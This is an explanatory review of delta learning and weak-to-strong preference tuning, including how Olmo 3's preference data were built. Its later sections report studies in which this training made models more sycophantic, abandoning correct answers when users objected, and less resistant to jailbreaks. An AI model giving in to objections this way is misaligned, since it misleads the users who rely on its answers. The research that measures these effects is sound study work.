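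Delta learning belongs to a wider line of research on training strong models with weak supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They then measured how much training on the supervisor's labels closed the accuracy gap between the supervisor and this comparison model.

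When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically closed about half the gap on language tasks. An extra loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Labelling preference pairs requires the same kind of judgement, so a strong judge trained by a weak one may label them poorly.

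For Burns and colleagues, a student succeeds when it beats its supervisor. Delta learning sets a harder test because the student must improve on its own earlier performance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for students trained on a weak model's labels and concludes that the weak model must generalise well. By contrast, the classifier theorem for delta learning requires only a gap between the two teachers, with no minimum accuracy for either. In both analyses, training for too long is a risk.

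In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), Yao, Ding and colleagues replaced labels with rankings of wrong answers. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They collected answers from several models, removed the correct ones, and trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the less wrong answer in each pair. Depending on the task and method, up to 7% of its answers became correct, although this training included no correct answers.

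Ranking the answers was the difficult part. The best method agreed with the measured degree of wrongness 70.9% of the time. Llama 3 8B, asked to compare pairs directly, agreed 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. For training, Yao and colleagues used rankings from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the student, or rankings computed from the correct answers. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for learning from weak answers than for learning from a weak judge.

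The supervisor can also supply a change in its own behaviour. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, first trained a small model with DPO and recorded how this changed the probability of each response. They then trained a larger model to make a similar change, aiming for

$$\pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{strong}}^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

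This has the same form as Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, with the small model after training in place of the chosen distribution and the same model before training in place of the rejected one. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, DPO raised a 1.5B Qwen model's score from 2.4 to 4.0. Transferring that change to a 7B model raised its score from 39.7 to 49.6, while training the 7B model directly with DPO gave a score of 39.3.

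Zhu and colleagues leave open why the larger model gains so much more. The exponent $\gamma$ may be part of the reason, because values below 1 magnify the change, and smaller values worked better in their tests. The information about which responses were better came originally from GPT-4, through UltraFeedback.

### Combining several pairs of teachers

The classifier also suggests that using several pairs of weak teachers could help the student more than using one. If the pairs have unrelated errors, their useful signals add up while their errors partly cancel. Ten pairs like the one in the example would raise the student's best accuracy from 80.2% to 81.7%.

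Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, using a method called Preference Delta Aggregation. Each weak supervisor was a pair of models from one family, labelled by the size heuristic. The researchers trained a separate adapter (a small set of changes to the student's weights) for each pair, then merged the adapters. They used three pairs for reasoning and four for search tasks, in which the model looks up information over several steps. The table gives the average scores of the student, Qwen3-8B.

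| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs mixed in one run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, merged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Merging improved the student by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. In the classifier, mixing the pairs in one run would move the student in the same direction as merging separate updates, because each update is independent of the student's current weights. In the language model, however, mixing did worse than the best single pair. Plain averaging of the reasoning adapters also did worse than the best single pair, scoring 76.5. The full gain required a method that first aligned the adapters with one another.

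The search results are a less pure test of delta learning because they come from ORPO, which combines preference tuning with imitation of the chosen responses. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO after DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Imitation alone does not explain the gain, since SFT on the chosen responses from one model pair (Qwen3 4B chosen over Qwen3 1.7B) made the student worse.

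They also checked the size heuristic against known answers. In only about a fifth of the pairs did exactly one response match the correct answer. Among those, the larger model was right in about 66% of reasoning pairs and 85% to 89% of search pairs.

A pair of search agents trained with ZeroSearch also failed. ZeroSearch uses a language model to simulate a search engine and invent its results. Training the student to prefer the 7B agent's outputs to the 3B agent's lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two agents had trained with different simulators and so differed in ways unrelated to general skill. Agents from SSRL, another self-training method, failed similarly. The researchers have no rule for predicting which pairs will combine well.

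### Supervising models beyond human ability

Geng and colleagues suggest that preference labels on human-level responses might help train models that surpass people, but they leave this to future work. If this worked, people could compare pairs of answers they understand and would never have to judge an answer better than any they could write. The student model would learn from the difference between the two answers and improve beyond both in the same direction.

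Someone must still know which answer is better on the quality that matters. Researchers know that model size was a good guide in these experiments because benchmarks with known answers confirmed it. The same benchmarks revealed the problem with the ZeroSearch pair. For a research proposal or a political strategy, one might instead prefer experts' work to beginners', but experts also differ in tone and vocabulary. As the experiments on style showed, a student may learn to recognise the author instead of the quality. Any fault more common among the preferred authors also becomes part of the delta, such as a mistaken doctrine that beginners have never heard of or a habit of giving in when a user objects.

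Geng and colleagues mention one way to avoid such guesswork, which is to deliberately damage a copy of an existing response, making the original the better of the two. Training on such pairs can teach a student model to avoid faults that people know how to introduce, but it gives no direct information about faults that people fail to notice.

It is also uncertain how far a student can continue in the right direction. The 2026 experiments by Sun and colleagues and in *Decomposing the Delta* used tasks that people can already solve and check. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining exposes strong models to a lot of human-level work, which may make human-level ability unusually easy to bring out. Abilities beyond that level may be harder to reach. They also expect future models to understand human behaviour in detail, which would make human errors easier to imitate.

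Finally, someone has to decide when to stop training. In the classifier example, training for twice the ideal amount erases the whole gain. Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks, using the correct labels to choose when to stop closed about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. People would not have those labels for tasks beyond human ability, so they would need another way to choose.

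## How did Olmo 3 use delta learning, and what unwanted behaviour came with it?

Several of the researchers behind the delta learning hypothesis also worked on Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B language models that the Allen Institute released in late 2025. Much of the preference data came from delta learning. The institute also published the data and the intermediate models, which let other researchers later retrain the 7B model on different pairs. They found that the preference stage had made the 7B model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

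### Reasoning models

Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. After pretraining, it goes through SFT on reasoning examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Olmo 3 also uses an LLM judge to reward chat responses at this stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that most developers of reasoning models had left out the DPO stage.

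The Olmo 3 team turned to delta learning because further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, one of the few open models with readable reasoning, made the student worse. There were also too few such models to fill a large pool for a judge, as Tülu 3 had done. The team used Qwen3 32B for every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B for every rejected one, on 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for statements about the model's identity, but did not filter the rejected ones because they thought a mistake there might make the contrast more useful.

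The table shows the result for a 7B development model. The average covers ten benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after more SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
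| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Before DPO, Qwen3 32B beat the student on all ten benchmarks, so the student was not a stronger model improved by two weaker ones. After DPO, the student passed it on only one, a coding test, by less than a point. The result shows that a model can learn from the contrast between responses that are no longer worth imitating.

Surprisingly, imitating a much better model hurt the student. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that this happened because Qwen3 32B's responses are weaker than the examples the student had already learned from during SFT. Alternatively, a 7B model may be unable to reproduce a 32B model's reasoning, or the additional SFT itself may have caused the harm. More SFT can harm a finished model even when the responses match its ability, as happened when Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own answers. Training the student further on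 its original SFT data would help to separate these explanations.

The team also tested whether DPO still helps when RLVR follows it. They ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from the 7B model, with and without DPO first:

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

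Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so small differences mean little. After RLVR, the average was 2.2 points higher with DPO than without it. DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. The increase also gives RLVR more correct attempts to reward.

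The exception is IFEval, which tests explicit formatting instructions. DPO lowered this score by 4.5 points in the development run, by 2.0 in the stage comparison, and by 1.4 for the 32B Think model. Each time, RLVR, which directly rewards following such instructions, then raised the score above its pre-DPO level.

### The mix for ordinary chat

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without long reasoning. Its preference data contain about 260,000 pairs. Roughly half come from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B with their reasoning mode switched off, labelled by the size heuristic. Nearly all the others come from a large pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Another 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations in which only the last reply differs.

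The judged pairs brought no improvement at first, even though the team had updated the recipe from the previous generation, OLMo 2, with a better judge and newer models. They suspected the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They then made sure weak models always contributed some candidates, and rejected the lowest-rated response instead of a random inferior one. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks for a 7B development model.

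| Preference data | Average | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Size-heuristic pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
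| Size-heuristic and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

Rejecting the worst response raised the average by 1.1 points. This is a fairly direct test of the delta, since it leaves the chosen responses unchanged. Pan and colleagues had found that the rejected response matters little, but their comparisons may have started from a wider gap.

The heuristic pairs did much better than the judged pairs on MATH, but they lowered IFEval by 4.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the judged pairs. Combining the two gave the best average. More than two-thirds of the combination's lead over the heuristic pairs comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose by 17.4 points, so the benefit is less general than it looks from the average.

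The preference data also had a length bias. In a fifth of the unfiltered heuristic pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs, keeping only those whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. Filtering shortened the student's answers and lowered some of its scores after DPO, mainly in mathematics. After RLVR, however, the 7B model did better if it had been trained on the filtered data. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a more concise model could make better use of the roughly 8,000 tokens that RLVR allowed for each response.

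As the dataset grew, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 heuristic pairs and could then decline, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving for longer. The team used benchmark results to choose the dataset size and learning rate.

### Problems in practice and adoption elsewhere

In their slides, Geng and Lambert describe problems they had not expected from the original experiments. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to make more things up in conversation, which Geng and Lambert traced to the length bias. The choice of prompts also had puzzling effects. Ettinger and colleagues report that, in one case, adding more coding prompts lowered the coding scores.

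The stages of training also interact. Geng and Lambert recall an SFT model that was worse than another but became much better after DPO. A team that picks the best model at each stage could therefore discard the one that would have been best after the final stage.

SmolLM3's developers arrived at a similar setup, according to Geng and Lambert. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes an open 3B model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues cite it as the exception among recent reasoning models because its developers used preference tuning, with pairs from models of different reasoning ability.

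The Allen Institute appears to have kept the method for a later 7B model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on that model, lists 259,922 preference pairs for the Instruct version, the same number as in Olmo 3's Instruct mix, so the institute very probably reused the data.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Think data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs initially left this model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe caused no such problem in an ordinary model. The developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks. They had tuned these mechanisms for the higher learning rates of earlier stages.

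### Giving in to users who object

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, which means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects to it. The usual benchmarks miss this effect. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All 49 models in the study could answer these questions correctly. After each correct answer, the researchers objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong. None of the objections proposed another answer. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

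| Model | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 13.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on the full mix | 31.6% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% |
| After DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on heuristic pairs only | 38.1% |
| After DPO on heuristic pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

(For the heuristic pairs alone, the main text of the paper gives 35% instead of 38.1%.)

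DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy, and RLVR did not reverse the increase. The heuristic pairs had the larger effect, making the student nearly three times as sycophantic as the model whose responses it was trained to prefer. The student had overshot its data in the same way with bold headings.

Reversing the labels removed the habit, but the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the student picked up the small model's wordiness and ran out of space before giving an answer.

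When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7% of the time. Sycophantic agreement therefore existed in Olmo 3 before DPO, but DPO made it much more common when the user objected without suggesting an alternative.

Blank and colleagues used Tülu 3 to check whether the prompts caused the behaviour. Tülu 3's judged preference data had lowered the 8B model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

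### How well the teachers predict the student

The formula given earlier for the optimum of DPO depends on $\pi_c/\pi_r$, the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two teachers. If the same reasoning extends to a whole behaviour, the student's sycophancy should depend on

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' rates of sycophantic agreement. This is only an approximation, because the formula concerns responses to the training prompts, while the test uses objections that hardly occur among them.

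Blank and colleagues trained students with 15 pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). That fit depends mostly on the pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios. For the ten pairs without it, $R^2$ is only about 0.2, calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix.

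The OLMo 2 pairs are better evidence that the models' sycophancy matters, not just their size, because the smaller model in that family is the more sycophantic one, at 46.4% compared with 27.1% for the larger. Preferring the larger model's responses left the student's sycophancy rate at 11.9%, slightly below where it started, while preferring the smaller model's responses raised it to 17.9%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the log-ratio does not reliably predict how much a student will change when its teachers differ only moderately.

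### A trait that no single example shows

Only 4% of the preference data are multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact. The chosen response did not abandon a correct answer under pressure in any of them. An LLM judge looking for agreement with users more generally found it in 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the visible examples should, if anything, have taught the student to resist agreeing with users who are wrong.

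Their explanation is that every pair carries a faint trace of how the two models differ, and these traces add up. In an idealised case, suppose each pair pulls the student toward sycophancy by one-hundredth of the random variation between pairs. The total pull grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but the total random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after 10,000 pairs, and after 125,000 the pull is about 3.5 times as large. When Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of the heuristic pairs, the student's rate did rise with the amount of data, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

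This would also explain why contrast has a stronger effect than imitation. What the two responses share largely cancels, leaving the consistent differences between the two models. SFT on the chosen responses from the full mix raised the rate to 21.3%, so the trait can also spread without contrast. Six other preference-tuning methods raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%, at or above the level reached with DPO. Some of the highest figures are less reliable because those students often failed to give a readable answer.

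A diffuse signal is hard to filter out. Blank and colleagues measured how DPO had changed the student's internal activity on the test questions, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the way that most resembled that change. In earlier research, removing 30,000 examples with this method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing 60,000 barely affected sycophancy.

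They also tried to find the most harmful pairs by instructing the model to yield to social pressure and checking which chosen responses the instruction made relatively more likely. Training on the top 25,000 pairs, with the usual Olmo 3 settings, made the student no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. Removing the top pairs did not help either. But the same selection method worked on an older preference dataset built without delta learning.

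Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge pick from the responses of a large pool of models. Their own results cast doubt on the first remedy. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B have nearly equal rates, 26.3% and 24.2%, yet preferring the 3B model's responses raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%. Preferring Qwen3 14B's responses over Qwen3 4B's raised the student's rate to 24.5%, although the 14B model was slightly less sycophantic. Judged pairs look safer, since they lowered the rate in Tülu 3 and raised it less in Olmo 3. A varied pool also weakens the stylistic shortcuts that Curci and colleagues found in single-pair data. But better models are often more sycophantic, and a judge that favours better responses will tend to pick theirs.

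The study covers only 7B and 8B students and one kind of factual test, so it is unclear how much the effect matters in larger models or in ordinary conversations.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

An earlier safety test by Geng and colleagues shows that a gap between the teachers cannot explain every side effect. They measured how well Tülu-3-8B-SFT resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) before and after DPO. Higher scores mean better resistance.

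| Preference data | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data | many models | many models | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |

The largest loss fits an inherited fault, since Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. But the student also lost 8.1 points with the Llama pair, whose chosen model is the harder of the two to jailbreak, and 11.0 points with the judged Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts all these datasets share, which may not bring out useful differences in safety. The students still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before DPO, with averages between 95.6 and 96.5 on those tests, compared with 96.2 before.
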